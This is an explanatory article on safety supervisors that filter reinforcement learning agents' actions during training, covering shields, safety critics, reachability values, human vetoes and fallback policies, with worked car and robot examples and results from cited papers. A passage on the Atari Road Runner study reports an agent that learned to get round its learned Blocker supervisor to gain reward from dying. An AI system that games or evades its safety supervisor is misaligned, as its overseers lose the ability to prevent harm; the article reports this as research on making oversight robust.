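# Safety supervisors that filter a reinforcement learning agent's actions during training

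## What is a safety supervisor, and what problem does it solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. A safety supervisor is a component that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones, so that the agent can keep learning without, for instance, wrecking the robot it controls. Researchers also call this component a safety filter or a shield. Most tests so far have used simulated control tasks and small robots.

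### How an agent learns

When a four-legged robot learns to run across a room, the agent controlling it reads the robot's *state* many times a second: the joint angles, the tilt of the body, and how fast each of them is changing. The agent then chooses an *action*, here a set of motor commands, and the robot moves into a new state. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has defined in advance, such as the distance covered since the last step. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor.

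The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that settles how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the arithmetic. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, which gives the agent a slight reason to hurry. A smaller γ shortens the agent's horizon: if a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds.

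The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. A robot in mid-stride and a robot tipping sideways may earn the same reward at that moment, but the tipping robot's state has a much lower value because its run is about to end. Many supervisors use the same kind of function to estimate future failures instead of future rewards.

### Why exploration is dangerous

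At the start the agent does not know which commands make the robot run, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of safety problems in machine learning, points out that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger, because they pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. This does no harm in a simulator, but OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes how a robot arm in a factory might flail about at the start of training and hit the people working next to it. The running robot may fall and be too damaged for further trials, a risk that *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* raises.

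An ordinary agent learns about danger only through the rewards it receives, so better reflexes would not remove the difficulty. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 points for every fall. The first time the robot leans too far, the agent has not yet learned that this is dangerous. Its estimates change after the fall, and at first they may change only for the last moment before it. The robot must fall more times before the low value spreads back to the earlier steps where it could still have caught itself. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, note that penalties in general work only if the agent breaks the rules often enough for the effect to spread back. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, concede that learning and safety seem at odds because an agent that can discover danger only by running into it must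 fail in order to learn.

### One step under supervision

The supervisor uses knowledge about danger that comes from outside the agent's own trials. At each step, the *task policy*, which is the part that learning improves, reads the state and proposes an action, such as a hard push with the hind legs. The supervisor checks whether this *proposed action* is acceptable in that state. It passes an acceptable action through unchanged and otherwise substitutes something else, such as the nearest acceptable action or a command from a *fallback policy*, a cautious routine that might make the robot crouch. The command that reaches the motors is the *executed action*. The robot moves, the agent receives the new state and the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the task policy.

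*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the supervisor as a function φ(s, a) that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. A perfect supervisor meets two conditions. The executed action φ(s, a) is safe whatever the task policy proposes, and φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a supervisor that always made the robot crouch would prevent every fall but also stop it from learning to run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this second condition minimum interference. A supervisor is *permissive* if it blocks few safe actions.

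For the task policy, the supervisor is part of the environment. The same command for a hard push makes the robot leap when it stands level and crouch when it leans. The world and the supervisor together are called the *filtered environment*. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) stresses a practical advantage of placing the supervisor after the controller, which is that engineers can let the controller change through learning without redesigning the supervisor. A sound supervisor protects an unskilled policy as well as an expert one.

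### Failure states and the safe set

The supervisor then depends on its test for which actions are acceptable. The designer first marks the *failure states*, which the robot must avoid. For the running robot, these are the states in which its body lies on the floor. They are easy to recognise, but the conditions that lead to them are much harder to write down, as Srinivasan and colleagues observe. The main work of building a supervisor is specifying those conditions.

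A supervisor has to block actions that make a later failure unavoidable, as well as those that produce a failure state at the next step. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but no amount of braking can prevent the collision.

A car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Once it is closer to the curb than that, braking can't keep it from reaching the curb. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), a hard stop on a dry road, with b = 8 m/s², takes about 31 metres. A supervisor that checks ten times a second and looks one step ahead would first reject an action about two metres from the curb, some 29 metres too late. Whether the car can stop in time depends on its speed as well as its position. At 40 km/h it needs less than 8 metres, so 20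 metres from the curb it can still stop, while at 80 km/h it can't. Stopping distance also depends on grip. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) mentions the case of a fast car on a slippery surface. If the road allows a deceleration of only 2 m/s², the stopping distance from 80 km/h rises to 123 metres.

The *safe set* consists of the states from which the agent can avoid failure indefinitely. For the car, ignoring steering, it contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d ≥ v²/(2b). Oh and colleagues define it in general as the largest set of states that contains no failure state and that the agent can always stay inside, whatever random noise is added to its actions.

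Papers differ in which states they call safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some use the word for every state that is not itself a failure. By that definition, a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery is still "safe" until it hits the floor. The safe set in the strict sense excludes that state because the robot can no longer avoid falling.

A supervisor that has the safe set needs to check only one step ahead. It accepts an action if every state that could follow is in the set, because the agent can still avoid failure from any of those states. Without the set, the supervisor has to look further ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that every lost state ends in failure within a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. A supervisor that could predict perfectly over that many steps would detect every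 lost state. For the car, the number is 28 checks, because a full stop takes 22.2/8, or about 2.8, seconds. No formula as simple as v²/(2b) exists for a legged robot, so its supervisor has to use an approximation of the safe set or an estimate learned from data.

### Penalties and cost limits

A designer could also leave the loop as it is and penalize failure. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, write that when a machine must reach a target among obstacles, low penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. With a high penalty, the running robot might learn to stand still.

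*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, includes a setting where any violation ends the episode and carries a heavy cost. Two methods that take such costs into account became so cautious in this setting that they earned almost no reward. The exception was a descent into a cave, which one of the two methods learned to complete without falling.

Dalal and colleagues compared penalties with a supervisor on four simulated tasks in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship to a target without touching the boundary. In the penalty runs, they penalised the agent for entering a strip along the boundary, tried six widths for the strip, and repeated each setting ten times. At every width, a substantial share of episodes ended at the boundary, and the best width differed from task to task without any pattern. With a supervisor that made the smallest correction needed to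 each action, no episodes ended at the boundary in any of the ten runs of each task.

The comparison favours the supervised agent. Before learning began, Dalal and colleagues trained the supervisor's model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, stopping an episode whenever the object crossed a boundary. The supervised agent therefore started with knowledge that the penalised agent had to gather for itself. A supervisor is meant to provide such knowledge, but the zero covers only the learning that came afterwards.

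Another approach sets a limit on the expected total cost. In a *constrained Markov decision process* the designer defines a cost function next to the reward function, for example a cost of 1 for each fall, and asks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost and d the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to state the problem. Its attraction is that the designer chooses an outcome, such as a tolerable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the agent meets it. Nobody has to guess the right fine beforehand.

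For a robot that is still learning, two gaps remain. First, the limit applies to an average. With d = 0.01, a policy under which the robot falls in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint, but that one fall can still break a leg. Oh and colleagues object to the formulation for this reason and instead require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Second, the robot can fall too often before training produces the final policy, since an algorithm that raises the fine in response to falls does so only after they have happened. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the formulation does not by itself provide a way to explore within the limits, and they recommend judging algorithms by their average cost over the whole of training, so that early failures count.

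Cost limits and supervisors are compatible, because a supervisor is one way to enforce a limit at every step. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, write their problem as a limit on the expected frequency of failure and use a supervisor to meet it.

### Where the supervisor comes from

A supervisor can be built without the agent first having to fail. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues brought the shield into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. They computed the shield before learning started, from a written safety specification and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. This method requires somebody to supply both the specification and the model.

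In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a person as the supervisor. The person watched an agent play Atari video games for four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and a program then learned to imitate those decisions. When the catastrophes were simple, this method prevented all of them. They concluded that harder environments would require an impractical amount of human labour.

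In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a *safety critic*, a function that estimates how likely failure is after a given action, on one task and used it to block risky actions while the agent learned another. They acknowledge that other researchers had already learned estimates of risk from data. Their method follows a two-stage pattern. In the first stage, the agent practises where failure does little harm, which can mean in a simulator, on a robot that moves slowly, or with a person standing by. Records of past accidents can also serve this purpose. This stage produces the supervisor and a *safe starting policy*, which already avoids failure but is not yet good at the task. In the second stage, the agent starts from that policy and continues learning where failure does serious harm, while the supervisor filters its actions.

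Both lines of work continue. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from data and keeps revising it as the agent gathers more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines a learned critic with a filter that changes each action as little as possible.

Under the two-stage pattern, the robot would do most of its falling in a simulator, where falls do less harm, and start on the real floor with a cautious walk and a supervisor trained on those falls. This helps only to the extent that the same actions are dangerous in both places. A simulator never behaves quite like the real system, a difference called the *simulation gap*. If the simulated road grips like dry asphalt and the real one is slick, the supervisor will let the car come within 31 metres of the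 curb when it needs 123.

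## How does a supervisor learn which actions are dangerous?

Without a formula for the safe set, a running robot's supervisor has to learn from recorded steps, including some that ended in a fall. Most methods use these records to estimate, for each action, either the probability that the robot will later fail or the smallest distance it will keep from failure. The supervisor can also learn from a person who watches the agent and vetoes dangerous actions.

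### The safety critic

A fall is easy to detect, so every recorded state s has a reliable label I(s), which is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 if it is not. Srinivasan and colleagues train a critic that takes all later steps into account. They reject the simplest option, a classifier that predicts from a state and an action whether the very next state is a failure, because it would raise the alarm far too late. The car speeding toward the curb could no longer brake by then, since all earlier steps are labeled "no failure".

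*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) defines the risk of a policy as the probability that an agent following it enters an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki show that this risk can be written as a return, a sum over future steps, so algorithms that estimate future reward can also estimate this risk.

Let Q(s, a) be the probability of failure when the agent takes action a in state s. If s is already a failure state, Q(s, a) is 1. Otherwise any failure still lies ahead, and Q(s, a) is the average, over everything that can happen next, of the probability of failure from there. Srinivasan and colleagues add a discount factor and write both cases as one equation:

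Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes in it. E is the expected value over the randomness of the world and the policy. The factor 1 − I(s) removes the second term in a failure state. Without it, a robot lying on the floor would count as a new failure at every step, and the total would no longer be a probability.

The discount factor γ is separate from the one for the task reward. A failure k steps ahead counts as γᵏ, so Q is somewhat below the true probability of failure, and if γ is too small, the supervisor can miss distant failures. For example, a car that has just missed its last chance to brake will hit the curb about 28 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the correct value for this state is 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75, and a supervisor with a risk threshold of 0.1 rejects the action that leads there. With γ = 0.9, the value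 is about 0.05, and the same supervisor allows the action even though the crash is certain.

The critic itself is a neural network, Q̂, which starts with arbitrary estimates. Training goes through recorded steps (s, a, s′, a′) and reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation:

loss = ( Q̂(s, a) − [ I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · Q̄(s′, a′) ] )²

Q̄ is a delayed copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting with every adjustment. Suppose Q̂ is 0.2 for a step in which the robot leaned to the left, the copy gives 0.6 for the stumble that followed, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 0.59, and training raises the estimate for the lean, even though the robot had not fallen in either state. Over many passes, high estimates spread back from the fall to the stumble and then to the lean. An agent that learns from penalties depends on the same slow process, but the critic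 can complete it before the agent starts work where falls do damage.

### Risk depends on the policy

Because a′ comes from the policy, an action has no fixed risk of its own. The risk depends on what the agent does afterwards.

Suppose a robot can approach the edge of a platform. At the edge it has two actions: "step back", which fails with probability 0.05, and "go on", which fails with probability 0.5. Take γ = 1, and assume that approaching is harmless in itself and always leads to the edge. If the agent then picks one of the two actions at random, approaching has a risk of

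0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275

A supervisor with a risk threshold of 0.1 would reject "go on" and leave only "step back", so approaching would have a risk of 0.05. The supervisor would forbid approaching if its critic were trained on the random agent, but allow it if the critic were trained on the supervised agent. Each critic is right about the agent that produced its data, but the supervised agent is the one that will run.

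Recorded data usually come from several policies, including the unskilled one from the start of training. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on the whole history can become too pessimistic, because even a cautious action may have been followed by a reckless one. In the example, the critic's estimate for approaching the edge passes 0.1 once more than 22% of the recorded visits to the edge come from the random agent. The error can persist because an agent that is not allowed to approach the edge collects no new data there.

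The SQRL algorithm therefore trains the critic on recent runs in which the critic has already filtered the actions. It also favours actions whose estimated risk is just under the threshold, to collect data on where safe actions become unsafe. These estimates hold only while the supervisor is on. If an engineer switched it off and the task policy still chose at random at the edge, the risk of approaching the edge would return to 0.275.

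### The worst case instead of the average

*Reachability analysis*, a method from control theory, uses a distance from failure instead of a probability of failure. The designer defines a safety margin g(s), such as the car's distance to the curb, that is positive outside the failure states and negative inside them. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur from state s onwards if the controller does everything it can to avoid failure. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

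The car's best option is to brake to a full stop, so V = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the curb, v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration. On a dry road, a car 20 metres from the curb at 40 km/h has a value of about 12 metres, which is the distance left after it stops. At 80 km/h the value is −11 metres, because the car would need another 11 metres of road to stop. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set.

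*When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the recursive equation for this value:

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest later margin, and maxₐ means choosing the best available action. Since the equation assumes the best action at every later step, a reckless action in the data does not lower the estimated safety of the state before it. A real controller may not find those best actions. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the largest safe set, from which some policy can avoid failure, and a particular policy's safe set, which lies inside it and is generally smaller.

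Rao and colleagues handle uncertainty by assuming that after the controller chooses an action, a disturbance such as a gust of wind takes the most harmful value it can have. At the platform edge, "step back" fails one time in twenty. If the designer includes that slip among the possible disturbances, V is negative at the edge and the supervisor forbids approaching it. If the designer leaves it out, the supervisor treats stepping back as perfectly safe. With a worst-case critic, the designer therefore doesn't have to choose a tolerable level of risk but does have to list what can go wrong, and one rare item on that list can change which actions the supervisor allows.

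Engineers can compute V exactly only for small problems. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* that the computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables, so they used reinforcement learning to approximate V. The equation above is a poor basis for learning because it can have many solutions. For a car permanently parked 20 metres from the curb, s′ equals s and the equation becomes V = min{20, V}. The correct answer, 20, satisfies it, but so does −5 or any other number below 20, so training on this equation would not correct a network whose initial estimate is too low.

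Fisac and colleagues solved this by adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

With γ = 0.99, the parked car's equation becomes V = 0.2 + 0.99 · min{20, V}, whose only solution is V = 20. In general, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. As with the safety critic, training computes the right-hand side from recorded steps and moves the network's estimate toward it.

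*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the method to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Under this reading, a lost state looks better than it is because the episode might end before the failure comes. For example, a robot arm might be 20 millimetres from a glass pane but unable to avoid ending up 1 millimetre past its surface at the next step and staying there. The true value is −1. With γ = 0.99, the equation gives 0.2 − 0.99 = −0.79, which still marks the state as lost. With γ = 0.9, it gives 2 − 0.9 = +1.1, and the supervisor would accept an action that leads to this state. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1.

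*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted equations achieve convergence by changing what the value means. It proposes a different discounted equation. In numerical experiments, the resulting boundary between safe and lost states closely matched that of exact methods. Whether a discounted method errs toward caution also depends on the problem. For tasks in which a robot must reach a goal as well as avoid failure, the method in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) errs on the side of caution, and the designer can make the error as small as desired.

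The distance to a curb is easy to measure, but some failures, such as spilling a drink, have no obvious margin. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) learns the margin from camera images. It uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action. A classifier trained on images with failure labels gives negative scores to failures and positive scores to everything else, and this score serves as g. The critic then learns V from sequences that the world model generates. The classifier scores only the present image, so predicting later failures depends entirely on the recursive equation. The state consists of 544 numbers, far too many to solve that equation exactly.

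### A filter from ordinary Q-learning

A reachability critic needs its own update rule. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* instead uses standard Q-learning, which estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for each action, and changes only the reward. The learned value is therefore a sum rather than a running minimum, and its sign shows whether a state is safe or failure can no longer be avoided.

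At each step outside the failure states, the safety agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that grows with its distance from failure. If it enters a failure state at step t, it receives −1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. This penalty grows over the episode to exactly offset discounting, so it always counts as −1/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99 and a car is bound from the start of an episode to hit the curb after 28 steps, it can first collect discounted rewards worth up to 24.5. A fixed penalty of 20 would be discounted to 15, so the total could be positive and the car could look safe. The growing penalty counts as −100, so the total can't exceed about −75. Discounted rewards can never add up to more than 100, so a state from which failure is unavoidable has a negative value however far ahead the failure lies.

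The penalty has no upper bound. After 1,000 steps it would exceed two million, so the method limits the length of training episodes.

The supervisor passes the proposed action if its value exceeds a threshold and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. Higher values mean safer actions, so raising the threshold makes the supervisor stricter, whereas raising a threshold on risk would make it more lenient. If the value estimates were perfect, the right threshold would be 0.

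The first test used a point that accelerates along a line, for which the exact safe set is known. The learned set at threshold 0 lay entirely inside the exact set. The second test used a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that moves at a constant speed (here 1.2 metres per second), so the agent can only steer it. The car had to reach a goal in a square four metres wide, and the shortest path crossed a forbidden circle in the middle. The results are averages over ten runs.

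| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Cost limit with an adjustable fine | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter earned the most reward of the methods without violations, although its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the adjustable fine. It used a threshold of 67.38, found by a parameter search. Theory had suggested 0, so the learned values were some way from perfect. The 100% figure comes from tests after training, but the safety agent needed episodes that ended in a failure state to learn its values.

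The filter is separate from the task policy, so it should work with any other task policy. It again prevented every violation when paired with two policies from other learning algorithms and with one that steered at random. With a fourth policy, it prevented 98.8% of violations.

The last test used a silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The filter had to keep the limb within 30 degrees of vertical while the limb followed a fixed series of commands. The safety agent had trained in a simulator built from recordings of random movements, and the simulator's predictions were off by about 15 degrees, half the permitted tilt. The limb stayed within bounds only with the threshold at 90, which made the filter very conservative. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor simulator, but the filter then permits fewer actions, and someone has to find the right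 threshold because the equation does not provide it.

### Learning from a person's vetoes

All these critics need examples of failure and a rule for recognising it. Saunders and colleagues let a person supply the rule. They did not formally define "catastrophe", but used the term for anything the overseer considered unacceptable even at the start of training.

A new agent played an Atari game at reduced speed while a researcher watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The system recorded each state and action and whether the researcher had intervened. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, on these records. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold to avoid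 missing catastrophes, even though it would block some harmless actions.

The Blocker evaluates one step at a time. This design fails for the speeding car, but it can work here because the labels come from a person who sees the catastrophe coming. The researchers also chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier.

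In Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. In Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where the agents still played well, and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

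A comparison agent that received the penalties but was free to carry out catastrophic actions never stopped causing catastrophes. The Pong experiments suggest this is because agents forget a danger they no longer encounter. Even after the supervised agent had mastered the game, it still proposed a catastrophic action about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers froze its policy and removed the randomness from its choices. While it was still learning, the probability of the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. A supervisor that blocks the action keeps these lapses from causing harm, but it has to stay in place after the agent seems to have learned.

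In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one with a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It was less reliable in Road Runner, where an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and can earn points more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top edge of the screen into the corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data included few if any such images, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that gains reward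 from a catastrophe will keep searching, by trial and error, for cases that its supervisor misjudges.

The cost in human time follows from a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The low ρ reflects an unskilled agent that tried the forbidden move constantly. Once it had learned to avoid the move, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it can fall from, they estimate at least a year.

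The safer an agent's starting policy, the fewer vetoes it produces for training the supervisor. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, possibly in a simulator. They also suggest calling in a person only when the agent nears danger or an unfamiliar situation, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### Automating the overseer since 2025

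Several recent systems automate part of the overseer's work. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) introduces a method that learns when to ask a person for help. After 5,000 steps, its agent matched one trained under continuous human supervision, and it requested less help than two earlier methods of this kind.

Work on physical robots usually starts from HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches a robot arm learn and takes over with a hand controller. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a module to do most of the operator's work on five tasks, such as inserting a memory chip and folding a towel. The human share of all robot steps during training fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success after training rose from 81% to 88%. In *UniIntervene++*, by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), the module keeps learning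 as the robot's policy improves. The module chooses between the policy and two kinds of automatic help, and it periodically lets the policy run alone to measure how well it performs. On a similar set of five tasks, the human share fell to 0.77%, compared with 14.3% for the best earlier system, and success averaged 90%.

These numbers measure saved labour more than prevented danger. Deng and colleagues' module adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and intervenes when the shortfall lasts. They argue that slow, unproductive exploration takes up more of an operator's time than catastrophic failure does. A rival system that reacts to predicted failures needed human help in 24.6% of steps, partly because some failures were hard to see in the images. A trigger based on stalled progress is not designed to stop an arm that is moving quickly toward a collision. Lin and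 colleagues keep a person ready to take over as a safety measure outside the learned system.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through 24 training runs, about 200,000 steps in all. Measured against a well-trained reference policy, the quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. People intervened after the robot had made no progress for a while or had lost ground, and their corrections were often worse than the reference policy's actions.

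A classifier trained on takeovers of stuck robots would learn to recognise stuck robots rather than dangerous actions. The overseers in the Atari study avoided this problem by agreeing in advance on what counted as a catastrophe and blocking only that. If operators step in for any reason, they would have to record which takeovers prevented harm before their data could train a safety supervisor.

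## What happens when the supervisor rejects an action?

A supervisor that rejects an action still has to send some command, because a moving machine keeps moving without one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts supervisors by how they choose that command. Some remove dangerous actions before the task policy chooses. Others replace a dangerous proposal with a command from another source, or change the proposal just enough to make it safe.

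Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), seven metres from a curb, on a dry road where it can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs 6.25 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the task policy picks one of five commands: accelerate at 2 m/s², coast, or brake at 2, 4 or 8 m/s². If it now picks acceleration, a tenth of a second later the car will have 5.99 metres left and need 6.50 to stop, so it will hit the curb however hard it then brakes. Coasting would also lead to a collision, with 6.00 metres left and 6.25 needed. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave just enough room to stop, provided the car then braked at the full 8 m/s².

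### Removing dangerous actions from the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place their shield either before the agent or after it. A shield before the agent removes accelerating and coasting from the available actions, and the task policy chooses among the three braking commands. A shield after the agent replaces the proposal to accelerate with a safe command. The task policy can also submit a ranking, such as accelerate, coast, brake at 2 m/s². The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe command, which here is to brake at 2 m/s².

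A shield placed before the agent requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. A shield placed after the agent also works with a policy that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield by treating control as a game on a coarse model of the environment. At each turn, the environment makes any move the model permits, and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the game ever reaches a failure state. Solving the game gives the model's safe set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system inside that set. Every state in the set has at least one such action, so there is always an action the shield can permit.

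One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow without any outflow would add 6 litres.

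The shield's model can leave out most of what the agent has to learn. In a driving test, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, while the agent learned from screen images. Computing a shield took two seconds or less for the driving test, the water tank and two grid worlds.

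However, the model has to cover everything the environment can do. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres would bring the tank to 102, and the shield would have allowed it.

A list of actions works only if there are finitely many actions. When an action is a continuous quantity such as a motor torque, the supervisor can draw actions from the task policy and discard the dangerous ones. The SQRL algorithm of Srinivasan and colleagues draws until the safety critic rates an action's risk below the threshold. Suppose the car's task policy chooses one of the three braking commands 10% of the time in this situation. It then takes ten draws on average to get one, and each braking command comes up as often as if a shield had removed the two non-braking commands. If the policy has come to favor the non-braking commands so strongly that it brakes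 only once in 1,000 draws, the average rises to 1,000 draws, and the supervisor has only a tenth of a second to make them.

### Handing over to a fallback policy

A fallback policy avoids the search by having a cautious command ready. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one policy for the task and another for getting out of danger. The supervisor switches between them at every step:

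executed action = a_task if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε, otherwise a_rec

Here a_task is the proposed action, a_rec is the fallback policy's action, Q is the safety critic's estimate of the risk, and ε is the risk threshold. For the car, a good fallback policy would brake at 8 m/s².

Both the critic and the fallback policy start from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For tasks in which a gripper had to pull a block out from among others, they guided it toward the block and added noise to its movements near the block to make toppling likely. These datasets contained 8,000 to 20,000 steps, of which 363 to 3,466 were violations.

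The critic learns from these records using the recursive equation for risk. The fallback policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates as low-risk. One version of the policy is a network that outputs an action directly. The other uses a learned model of the system to plan several steps ahead and picks the plan with the lowest total risk. Both the critic and the fallback policy keep learning while the agent works on its task.

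The handover comes late if the critic's discount factor is low. Thananjeyan and colleagues used discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85, with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. At these settings, a certain failure triggers the handover only two to eight steps before it happens. That would be too late for the car, because if it accelerates now, it will hit the curb in 11 steps even if it then brakes fully. A robot that moves in small steps and stops almost at once can still turn away. When the researchers raised the discount factor too far, the estimated risk spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

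They tested the method on six simulated tasks: three in which a point moves around obstacles, a maze seen only through images, and two block-extraction tasks, one of them with a second arm moving through the workspace. Each violation ended the episode. They compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignored safety and with five earlier methods, which subtract a penalty from the reward or build a limit on risk into the training of a single policy. One of the five was SQRL. All methods with a safety critic received the same recorded violations. The measure was

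(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

counted over the whole of training and averaged over ten runs. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the block task with the moving arm, it completed fewer extractions than the best competitor. On both block tasks the planning version did far better than the direct one, which suggests that the quality of the fallback policy matters as much as the alarm.

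The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, whose arms are delicate and expensive. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method. This comparison rests on less evidence than the simulated ones. It used three runs per method and included only two competitors, one that limits risk through an adjustable penalty and the agent that ignored safety. The ratio also leaves out the violations recorded before training, which on this robot occurred in 649 of 6,000 steps.

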